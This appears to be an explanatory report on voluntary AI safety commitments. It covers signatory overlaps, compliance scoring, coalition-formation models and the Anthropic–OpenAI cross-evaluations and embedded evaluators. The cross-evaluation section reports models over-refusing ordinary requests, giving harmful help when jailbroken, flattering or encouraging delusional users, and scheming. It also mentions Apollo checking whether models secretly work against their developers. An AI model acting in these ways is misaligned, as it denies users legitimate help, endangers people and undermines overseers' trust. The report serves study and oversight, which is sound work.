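# How voluntary AI safety agreements split into rival groups, and what keeps them together

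## Voluntary safety agreements and what counts as a split

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to test, secure, report on or limit its systems when no law requires it to. Developers have made such promises alone, in pairs, through industry associations and at the invitation of governments. New promises seldom cancel old ones, so by the autumn of 2026 several existed at once, each with its own list of signatories.

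Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security in November, according to the list in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on both lists. The call's text, which the Élysée published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites as part of its groundwork the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety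 Group Takes Shape*.

These pledges raise three questions. Do such agreements settle into rival blocs that differ in size or strictness? How does one company's decision to join affect whether the next one joins? And which rules on membership, enforcement and content keep an agreement from splitting?

### What each kind of agreement can bind a firm to do

The simplest kind of voluntary safety agreement is a developer's own published safety policy, which does not bind competitors. The company can make the policy as strict as it likes, but it also interprets the policy and may rewrite it. Pressure to follow it comes from staff, customers and investors who compare the company's conduct with the text. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company whose public claims deceive consumers.

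A bilateral agreement has two parties, either two developers or a developer and a public body. It can be a legally enforceable contract or a looser memorandum. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each made a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, that let the institute examine their models directly. Each party to a bilateral agreement knows whose conduct to watch and can withdraw if the other breaks the agreement. A plurilateral agreement includes several, but not all, of the companies concerned, and it is harder to tell which party has broken it.

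An industry body gives companies an organisation that outlasts any single agreement. The main one for advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Such a body can write technical standards, share sensitive information only among its members and make membership depend on conduct. The heaviest sanction it can impose is usually to expel a member. Competition law also limits what rivals may agree on, especially prices and output.

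When a government hosts a pledge, it chooses whom to invite and usually drafts a text short enough for all of them to sign. Unless the text provides for a penalty, the government can do little to enforce the pledge beyond praising or embarrassing signatories.

A voluntary code works differently when it is tied to a law, because the regulator has power over companies whether or not they sign. Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the duties under the AI Act are binding. A signatory may use the code to show that it meets those duties, and a company that refuses to sign must show it in some other way.

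### A test for fragmentation

When two agreements, A and B, cover the same conduct, such as outside testing before a model's release, the field has split on that conduct if some companies are in A alone, others are in B alone, and meeting A's terms does not satisfy B's. Testing for a split means counting the companies in A alone, in B alone, in both and in neither, then comparing the terms, since different lists of signatories do not by themselves make a split. The count matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day.

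A split between two agreements is soft if a company could satisfy both by doing extra work, and hard if their terms conflict or if joining one bars a company from joining the other. Mutual recognition, in which each agreement accepts the other's audits or certificates, can close a soft split without merging the agreements.

The counts separate four patterns:

| Pattern | In A alone | In both | In B alone |
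|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint blocs | some | none | some |
| Nested groups | some | some | none |
| Overlapping groups with a common core | some | some | some |
| One agreement with holdouts | all members | no B exists | no B exists |

If American developers all signed one text and Chinese developers another, and no company signed both, they would form disjoint blocs. No company would then have to follow both texts, so nobody inside the industry would have much reason to remove the differences between them.

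By the end of 2024, all six members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed the commitments that the White House began collecting in 2023, as had ten other companies. The Forum was therefore nested within the larger group of signatories. In this arrangement, the larger agreement sets minimum standards that the smaller group can add to.

Overlap is different from a split, as the White House and Seoul agreements show. In the lists Wang and colleagues give, each agreement has sixteen signatories, and nine companies signed both: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven signed only the White House agreement, including Apple and Nvidia, and seven signed only the Seoul one, including xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The nine that signed both at least saw no conflict that kept them from doing so. They also have a practical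 reason to want the two agreements to converge, since they would otherwise do similar work twice.

Holdouts leave a gap in an agreement's coverage but do not form a rival bloc. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting of September 2026 and did not sign the accord, but that does not by itself commit Microsoft to a competing set of terms. The worry is that holdouts will free-ride, benefiting from the safety or public confidence that members' efforts create.

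### Depth and breadth

Breadth is the share of relevant companies that an agreement covers. Depth is how much the agreement requires of them, best measured against what they would have done anyway. By that measure, a promise to do what every company already does has no depth, even if it is strictly worded.

Deeper agreements, which ask more of each developer, tend to attract fewer of them. Suppose there are ten developers, and an agreement asks for ten staff-months of safety testing per model. Four sign, which yields forty staff-months if each releases one model. If a softer version asks for three staff-months and all ten sign, the yield is thirty. The deeper agreement produces more testing in total, but the broader one commits every developer to some testing. If one badly tested model can do most of the harm, covering the six developers outside the deeper agreement matters more than the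 ten extra staff-months. Nested groups, in which some members of a broad agreement accept stricter terms, are one way to get some of both.

### What a split can cost

The most direct burden of a split falls on companies under strict terms, which must run tests and accept delays that rivals under lenient terms avoid. If customers do not reward the difference, the strict companies have reason to leave or to press for softer rules. If the public gives equal credit for signing either agreement, newcomers may also be tempted to choose the less demanding one, and the lenient bloc grows.

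Audit methods can diverge even within one agreement. The accord of September 2026 asks each signatory to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard, in *US AI accord*, notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method. Methods are more likely to diverge between two agreements, and a pass under one may then not count under the other. In that case, the developer pays for two audits, and outsiders have no common scale for comparing two companies' models.

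The most serious loss from a split may be incident reports, because a near miss at one laboratory can warn all the others. Companies prefer to share this information within a closed group. Of the sixteen White House signatories, Wang and colleagues found only seven with public evidence of belonging to a forum whose members share information on risks, and six of those seven were members of the Forum. If rival blocs don't share incident reports with each other, an engineer in one can repeat a failure that the other already understands.

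Separate agreements have benefits as well as these costs. They let companies try different methods before anyone knows which works, and a small group may agree to stricter terms than everyone would accept. Whether a given split does harm depends on which of the costs it brings.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Leading AI companies made their first major set of promises to a government in three rounds. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024.

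The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Two concern safety. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and to work toward sharing information on risks with each other and with governments. Two concern security. The companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers needed to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four cover marking AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

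In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the benchmarks. A company behind the leaders could therefore have released many models without any of them being covered. For the September group, the White House changed the benchmark to each signatory's own most advanced model, so the same eight headings also covered less powerful models.

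The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text sets no penalty for a breach and appoints nobody to check for one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described the pledges as non-binding when they appeared, and the White House called them only a first step toward binding obligations.

Wang and colleagues later tried to determine what the companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, each based on wording from the text. For example, a company earned a point on the promise to empower trust and safety teams if its documents identified such a team and indicated that it had adequate resources or authority to act. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by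 discussion. The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

| Group | Companies | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% | 19.5 |
| Signed July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 15.6 |
| Signed September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 6.4 |
| Signed July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% | – |
| Frontier Model Forum members | 6 | 74.4% | 6.9 |
| Signatories outside the Forum | 10 | 40.7% | 11.4 |

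OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points. The gap between early and late signatories may not be due to timing, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members and Inflection, so comparing early with late signatories is almost the same as comparing Forum members with the rest. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. This suggests that Forum membership is more closely related to conduct than signing early is, though one company is too little evidence to be sure. The scores also don't show that the Forum improved anyone's conduct, since large developers with safety staff were the most likely to found or join it.

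The indicators also show that signatories met some commitments more fully than others. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which the market rewards anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of red-teaming across all the risk areas listed in the agreement. The commitment on marking AI-generated content has the highest average score, 92.2%, largely because companies with no audio or image models got the points automatically. The average was 83.9% among the eight companies that had such models.

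The protection of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, whether one uses the 17% in the paper's abstract or the 22.9% in its results section. The averages differ only because the paper lists Palantir among the companies with zero in one place and gives it a perfect score in another. The group averages in the table match the perfect score.

A low score means that the researchers found no public proof, but a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. The signatories had promised to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reports, and companies have good reasons to say little about how they guard model weights. Yes-or-no scoring also gives a token effort the same point as a serious one, and vague phrases such as "protect children" left much to the scorers' judgment. Apple had signed five months earlier, while the other companies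 had signed more than fifteen months earlier. The scores record conduct up to the end of 2024 and don't show how much of it the commitments caused.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what counts as fulfilment, fit each company's role and require regular public reports. The White House asked even companies that largely do not build models to guard model weights, so the agreement was less broad in practice than its sixteen signatures suggest. Membership grew from seven companies to sixteen, but counting signatures would miss the high-scoring group of six that appears in the published evidence.

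## Why agreements spread, stall or divide: the formal models

Economists have several models of why an agreement attracts more firms, stops growing at a few, or splits into rival groups. They developed most of these models for cartels, technical standards and environmental treaties, but the logic applies to any group that firms join by choice. The examples below apply each model to nine identical firms. The payoffs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

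### Free-riding

Suppose nine firms can join a safety agreement, and each firm that joins pays 1 for extra testing. Each firm's testing is worth 0.4 to every one of the nine, including itself, because fewer accidents mean more public trust in the whole industry. A firm that tests alone loses 0.6. If all nine test, each gains 9 × 0.4 − 1 = 2.6.

In a 1983 paper on cartels, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out the usual definition of a stable agreement, one that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994, assuming that members do whatever is best for them as a group. Under that assumption, two members would not test, since each would give up 1 and get back 0.8, but three would, since each would get back 1.2.

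The stable agreement therefore has three members. Each gets 0.2, while each of the six outsiders gets 1.2. If a member leaves, the other two stop testing and its payoff falls from 0.2 to zero, so it stays. A fourth firm would get 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.6 by joining, half of what it gets outside. Larger agreements are unstable for the same reason. If all nine firms are members, one can raise its payoff from 2.6 to 3.2 by leaving, because the other eight will keep testing. Every firm would also rather be one of the six outsiders than one of the three members, which may delay or prevent the agreement.

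Barrett also found that a treaty attracts many countries only when they gain little from cooperating. The same happens here if each firm's testing is worth 0.15 to each of the others instead of 0.4. Testing is then worthwhile only with at least seven members, so the stable agreement grows from three firms to seven. But each member gains only 0.05, and even full cooperation would give each firm just 0.35. A long list of signatories can therefore be a sign that an agreement achieves little.

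The limit of three members also depends on there being only one agreement. Suppose three of the six outsiders form a second one on the same terms. Six firms now test, and each new member gets 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, up from 1.2. The last three firms can then raise their payoffs from 2.4 to 2.6 by forming a third. All nine firms now test in three separate groups, and none wants to leave, because its two partners would stop testing and its payoff would fall to 2.4. So a split can produce more safety than a single agreement that has stalled. But this result is fragile, because three firms have to move together each time and each must believe that its exit would end its group's testing. A minimum participation clause could write that consequence into the agreement.

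### Network effects and critical mass

Membership can also become more valuable as an agreement grows. Customers may come to recognise a common certificate, for example, and members may learn more from each other's incident reports. Similarly, *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement* describes how access to members-only trade or research agreements can draw more countries into a climate coalition, and how membership can itself benefit a country by making it part of a social network.

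Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, and separately Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, worked out the theory of such network effects in the 1980s for products that become more useful as more people use them. To add a network effect to the example, suppose that each member gains 0.25 for every other member, and that members now keep testing however few of them there are. Joining still costs a firm 0.6, which is the cost of testing minus the 0.4 that its own testing is worth to it. With two members already in, a newcomer gets 0.5, which is less than that cost, but with three it gets 0.75. Three is therefore the critical mass, the number of members at which each remaining firm gains by joining. The fourth firm to join gains 0.15 and the ninth gains 1.4.

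This leaves two stable outcomes, one in which nobody joins and one in which all nine firms join and each gets 4.6. A group of three can shrink or grow, depending on who moves first. Each member has only two partners and would gain 0.1 by leaving, but any outsider would gain by joining. A government that brings four firms to the same signing ceremony can therefore lead all nine to join. The second round of signatures on the White House commitments of 2023 fits this pattern. However, the same administration recruited the companies in both rounds, so the later ones may have been responding to the White House and not to the earlier signatures.

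An agreement can also stall with only some firms in it. If members may stop testing when their group is too small, as in the free-riding example, a group of two is stable. Each member gets 0.05, and a third firm would lose 0.1 by joining.

Now suppose the nine firms have already divided into two equivalent agreements, one with five members and one with four. All nine test, so the agreements differ only in the number of partners. A firm in the smaller group has three partners and would have five in the larger one, so it gains 0.5 by moving. The next firm to move gains 1, the next 1.5 and the last 2, so if moving is free, all four end up in the larger agreement.

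Switching usually costs something, since a firm may need a new audit or have to rewrite its testing procedures. If it costs more than 0.5, no firm will switch alone. If the four switched together, each would have eight partners instead of three, a gain of 1.25 before switching costs. So when switching costs between 0.5 and 1.25, the two agreements can persist even though all nine firms would be better off with one. Mutual recognition could provide the same benefit without any firm switching.

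Lasting splits are common in practice. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, note that incompatible standards often persist even in markets with network effects, which in theory should tip towards a single standard. Their cases include railway gauges and instant messaging. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, describes many standards groups in information technology, some of which cooperate while others compete.

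### Exclusion and unequal blocs

In the examples so far, members welcome any outsider that wants to join. But when joining lowers a firm's costs, members have a reason to keep others out, because they then have a cost advantage over the firms outside. A safety agreement could lower costs if members shared testing tools, or if one audit satisfied many customers.

Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, studied associations of this kind, including research joint ventures and groups that adopt common standards. He found that the associations that form are unequal in size and inefficient. Belleflamme (1997), in *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, restated the model and extended it to firms that differ from one another.

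In the model, n firms sell the same product. A firm in a bloc of a members has a unit cost of C − a, so each additional member lowers every member's unit cost by 1. The price is D minus the total quantity sold. Each firm chooses the quantity that maximises its profit, taking its rivals' quantities as given. That quantity equals the firm's margin, which is the price minus its unit cost, so its profit is the quantity squared.

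Adding up all the firms' quantities gives a price of (D + the sum of all unit costs) / (n + 1). Each of the a firms in a bloc saves a, so the bloc as a whole saves a², and the savings of all firms together come to Σa², where the sum runs over all blocs. Substituting this into the price, and subtracting the firm's own cost, gives the quantity that each firm sells:

quantity = [D − C + (n + 1)a − Σa²] / (n + 1)

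D, C and n are fixed, so a firm's profit rises and falls with the index (n + 1)a − Σa². The first term is the benefit of the firm's own savings. The second is the harm from everyone's savings, which push the price down. For nine firms, the index takes these values:

| Blocs | Index for each firm in the larger bloc | Index for each firm in the smaller bloc |
|---|---|---|
| Nine firms, each alone | 1 | – |
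| Five and four | 9 | −1 |
| Six and three | 15 | −15 |
| Seven and two | 17 | −33 |
| Eight and one | 15 | −55 |
| All nine together | 9 | – |

If the first bloc has *a* of the *n* firms and the rest form a second bloc, the first bloc's index is (*n* + 1)*a* − *a*² − (*n* − *a*)². This is highest when *a* = (3*n* + 1)/4, which is seven when there are nine firms. The other two firms do best by forming a bloc together, since their index would be −41 if each stood alone. The nine firms therefore split into blocs of seven and two, even though they started out identical.

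A negative index means low sales, but not necessarily a loss. If D − C is 100, each of the seven sells 11.7 units and makes a profit of about 137, while each of the other two sells 6.7 units and makes about 45. With all nine in one bloc, each would sell 10.9 units and make about 119. The split is inefficient because it lowers the industry's total profit from about 1,069 to 1,048 and its total sales from 98.1 units to 95.3.

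The two outsiders would like to join the seven, but the members refuse because admitting one would help a competitor more than it would help them. The newcomer's index would rise from −33 to 15, while each existing member's would fall from 17 to 15. An eighth member would lower each existing member's costs by another 1, adding 10 to the index, but would also raise Σa² from 53 to 65, subtracting 12.

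The bloc of seven can last only if it can turn other firms away. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) describes a procedure that allows this. One firm proposes a bloc, and the firms it names accept or reject the proposal in turn. A firm that rejects it makes the next proposal. Once a bloc has formed, it can neither admit new members nor break up. With nine firms, the first proposes a bloc of seven, and the other six accept because no other arrangement offers them more.

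Under open membership, where any firm that accepts the terms may join, the same nine firms end up in one bloc. Joining raises the eighth firm's index from −33 to 15 and the ninth's from −55 to 9. No firm then leaves, because its index would fall to −55. According to Belleflamme, Yi reached the same result in 1997 with a very similar model. The original seven firms' index falls from 17 to 9 as the bloc grows, so they have reason to insist on exclusive membership, where existing members decide who joins.

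Open membership produces a single bloc less reliably when the firms differ. In one of Belleflamme's examples, four firms save 1, 3, 5 and 6 for each member of their bloc. If all four are together, the first firm saves little but helps its three rivals a great deal, so it does better to stay outside, and the other three remain together. If the second firm saves 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always wants to move. A company that gets little out of an agreement may therefore stay out to avoid strengthening its competitors.

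Firms may also disagree about which of two agreements suits them. In Belleflamme's model, each firm has a taste t between 0 and 1, and saves 1 − t per member in the first agreement and t per member in the second. When both agreements survive, every member of the second has a higher t than any member of the first. With nine firms ranked by taste, only one agreement survives if each firm's t differs from the next by less than about 0.088. But if the average taste is 0.5, a single agreement cannot hold once the lowest taste is below about 0.148 and the highest is above about 0.852. Open admission would not by itself unite companies that want very different things from an agreement.

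The best membership rule also depends on how the agreement affects outsiders. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, compared six sets of rules for cases where outsiders benefit from an agreement. In these cases, agreements are easier to sustain when membership is exclusive rather than open, and when more of the parties must consent before a group forms. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* reaches a similar conclusion about research groups whose findings leak to outsiders. When the leaks are large, exclusive membership leads to more concentrated groups and more research. Under either rule, though, free-riding usually prevents a group that includes everyone.

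### Agreements made in pairs

Developers can also cooperate through a web of two-party agreements, with no common text. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles 2019) traces the simplest model of how such a web forms to Roger Myerson. In this model, each firm names the others it wants to link with, and a link forms only if both firms name each other. Having no links is always an equilibrium, because a firm that nobody else has named gains nothing by naming others.

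Matthew Jackson and Asher Wolinsky proposed a different test, pairwise stability, in 1996. A network is pairwise stable if no firm would gain by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked firms would both agree to add one. This avoids the deadlock in Myerson's game, because two firms that would both benefit from a link can agree to form it.

A network can be pairwise stable and still lack worthwhile links. Jackson's *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (2003) reviews this conflict between what individual members want and what is best for the whole network. Suppose two developers consider exchanging incident reports, at a cost of 0.3 each. The first has seen few failures and would gain 0.9 from the other's reports, while the second has seen many and would gain only 0.2. Together they would be 0.5 better off, but the second developer would lose 0.1, so it declines unless it gets something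 else in return.

Paul Belleflamme and Francis Bloch applied the test in 2004 to market-sharing deals, in which two firms each promise to stay out of the other's home market. When the firms and markets are identical, the stable networks consist of separate groups of different sizes. Every firm in a group has a deal with every other member and with no firm outside it.

The groups differ in size because firms in equal groups gain from making deals with each other. Suppose each of the nine firms has a home market, and a seller earns 1 in a market with nine sellers. Its earnings triple for each seller that stays away. In two groups of three, each firm's home market has seven sellers, because its two partners stay out, so the firm earns 9 at home. If a firm from one group and a firm from the other agree to stay out of each other's home markets, each gives up 9 abroad, but its home earnings rise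 from 9 to 27. Both firms therefore accept the deal, and the groups start to merge.

Now suppose the groups have six and three members. A firm in the group of three earns 9 at home and 243 in the home market of a firm in the group of six, where only four sellers remain. If the two made a deal, the firm from the smaller group would lose that 243 and gain only 18 at home, so it refuses and the groups stay apart.

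This result does not carry over directly to safety. Two developers that test each other's models need not give up any customers, so a small group can link with a large one without a loss comparable to the 243. Competition authorities would also treat a promise to stay out of a rival's market very differently from an exchange of test results. The same method can still be used to check whether both sides of each pair would gain from an agreement, given the agreements they already have. Bloch (2002), in *Coalitions and Networks in Industrial Organization*, found that two-party negotiations produce more cooperation than multilateral agreements in the models he surveyed. Those models concern collusion and cost-cutting alliances, so they are only weak evidence that the same holds for safety pacts.

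### The Unix alliances

In 1995, Robert Axelrod and colleagues tested a model of rival alliances using nine computer companies. In 1988, each company had to choose between two alliances, the Open Software Foundation and a group backed by AT&T, that promoted competing versions of the Unix operating system.

As Belleflamme describes the study, it assumes that a company prefers a larger alliance, because the alliance's standard is more likely to succeed. It also assumes that a company prefers to avoid allying with rivals, especially close ones, because those rivals would share the benefits of the alliance's work. The researchers looked for divisions in which no single company would gain by switching sides. Nine companies can divide between two alliances in 256 ways, counting the case where all choose the same one. According to Belleflamme, the model gave a robust estimate of the actual line-up.

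Under the second assumption, a split can last even without a switching cost. In the earlier example, a firm gained 0.5 by moving from the agreement of four to the agreement of five. Suppose two of the five are its close rivals, and sharing an agreement with each lowers its payoff by 0.3. If it has no close rivals in its present group, moving would leave it 0.1 worse off.

Axelrod and colleagues also argued that such contests usually involve only two alliances because each extra design lowers the chance that any of them becomes the standard. That reason is weaker for safety agreements, since a company can often follow several sets of testing rules at once. The Unix study also covers a single case whose outcome was already known. It shows that size and rivalry could explain which companies joined which alliance, but companies choosing between safety agreements may care less about who else has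 joined.

### Simulated AI races

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated AI races to see how the pattern of competition affects safety. Each developer is either always safe or always unsafe. Precautions lower a safe developer's payoff in every round, while unsafe developers skip them and move faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, which is shared if there is a tie. An unsafe developer may lose everything in a disaster, and customers may reject its products if they find out it was unsafe.

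The developers are connected in a network, and each races only against its neighbours, the developers it is linked to. From time to time, a developer compares its total payoff with a neighbour's and may copy the neighbour's conduct, which is more likely if the neighbour has done better. The researchers compared networks where every developer has the same number of links with networks where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few.

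In a short race where every developer competes with every other, developers drift towards unsafe conduct over a wide range of risks where safe development is better for society. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, this happens when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Placing developers on a grid, with four neighbours each, makes almost no difference. In networks where some developers have more neighbours than others, unsafe conduct is much less common in a short race. In a long race, these networks sometimes increase unsafe conduct even where safety is better for society.

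Cimpeanu and colleagues then made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In the short race, making the hubs safe sharply increased safety among the rest, and adding less connected developers afterwards had little further effect. In the long race, making only the largest hub safe (0.1% of the population) was enough in most runs to make everyone safe. This happened even where the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for society.

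These results depend heavily on how payoffs are calculated. A hub takes part in more races and adds up its winnings from all of them, so its neighbours see a high total and copy it. Dividing each developer's payoff by its number of links made the uneven networks behave much like the even ones. The simulated populations ranged from 100 to 1,024 developers, whereas only a few companies work at the frontier of AI. Nearly all of those companies compete with one another, so they are closer to the fully connected network, where the benefit did not appear.

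The links in these simulations represent competition and imitation. The simulations do not include signing, so they cannot show whether one company's signature leads another to sign. They do suggest that, when companies copy successful rivals, the conduct of one very visible developer may matter more than several more signatures from smaller developers.

### Which model fits a real agreement

The most important question about a real agreement is whether it helps or harms the firms outside it. In the free-riding example, three members raise each outsider's payoff from zero to 1.2. In the exclusion example, the index of the two outsiders falls from 1, when all nine firms stand alone, to −33.

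The terms of an agreement can help show whether it benefits or harms outsiders. Outsiders benefit if members publish their testing methods, or if the members' work makes the public trust the whole industry more. They lose if members keep incident reports to themselves, or if large customers buy only from certified companies. One agreement can do both. An industry body might publish its standards but share incident reports only with members, which would encourage outsiders to free-ride on the standards and compete for admission to get the reports.

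Outsiders' behaviour is also useful evidence. Companies that turn down invitations may be free-riding, while a refused application suggests exclusion. Neither sign is conclusive. A company may also decline because it dislikes the terms, and members may refuse an applicant because its safety record is poor.

When an agreement is open to all, its spread depends partly on whether membership becomes more valuable as more companies join. If it does, the number of early signatories matters a great deal, and a company's reason for staying out may disappear once a few more have joined. Otherwise, more signatures will do little to persuade the next company, and the agreement needs some other reward for joining or penalty for staying out.

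When two agreements already exist, the models of rival blocs fit poorly if the split is soft and a company can easily satisfy both. They fit better if the split is hard, if switching is difficult, or if a company's closest competitors are all in the other group.

In Bloch's model, each new member lowers every other member's costs. Most safety pledges commit companies to additional work, so members are likely to exclude others only when shared tools, information or access to customers are worth more to a member than that work costs.

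## Promises between two labs, and promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly, but they have come closer than other frontier developers to a bilateral safety agreement. They tested each other's models in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Several developers' safety policies also include provisions about competitors, so even a promise that a company makes alone may depend on what its rivals do.

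### The cross-tests of 2025

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that both companies used the programming interface available to any paying developer. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its models, because these would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic could not use tests that needed the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, but not GPT-5, which OpenAI had yet to release.

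Anthropic mainly tested how models behave under pressure or temptation. An automated auditor built on its own model, Claude, invented situations and held long conversations with each model, and a second copy of Claude scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs, when their instructions encouraged it. In most of the tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best models or better, but it wrongly refused requests in about 4% of the edge cases, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, agreeing with or praising users too readily. In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed delusional.

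OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models did well at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests. They were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to provoke made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more errors. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

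Neither company treated the results as a precise ranking. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, for example, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of the conversations. The results were more useful for showing each company its models in situations that its own staff had not tried. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour.

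The exchange would be pairwise stable, since both companies had something to gain from it. But it committed neither company to anything afterwards. All the models were already on the market, so no release depended on the results. In their reports, the companies set no date for a second round and named no third developer to join. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organising. They thought publishing test materials would reach more developers, and Anthropic has released several sets. Any company can use published tests without offering anything in return, but it can also keep the results to itself.

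### Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's match

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its first proposal was that every frontier developer should host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them.

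Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that independent evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The two companies had made matching promises but had no joint text, and nobody had defined "employee-like".

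Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why one company's promise might lead to another's. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this "Race to the Top" is strongest when the leading company starts it, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that recruits may name a practice because they want to fit in, which could mislead rivals about how much it matters.

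The two companies then had to agree terms with evaluators. Both had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work with employee-like access.

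OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR employees, under a pledge of permanent access | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
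| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Some internal models, code, data and documents, depending on the evaluation |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages its employees to share information freely | Apollo may speak with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
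| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may publicly dispute redactions | Apollo will publish reports and may explain the limits on its work |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's team, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the six-week limit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

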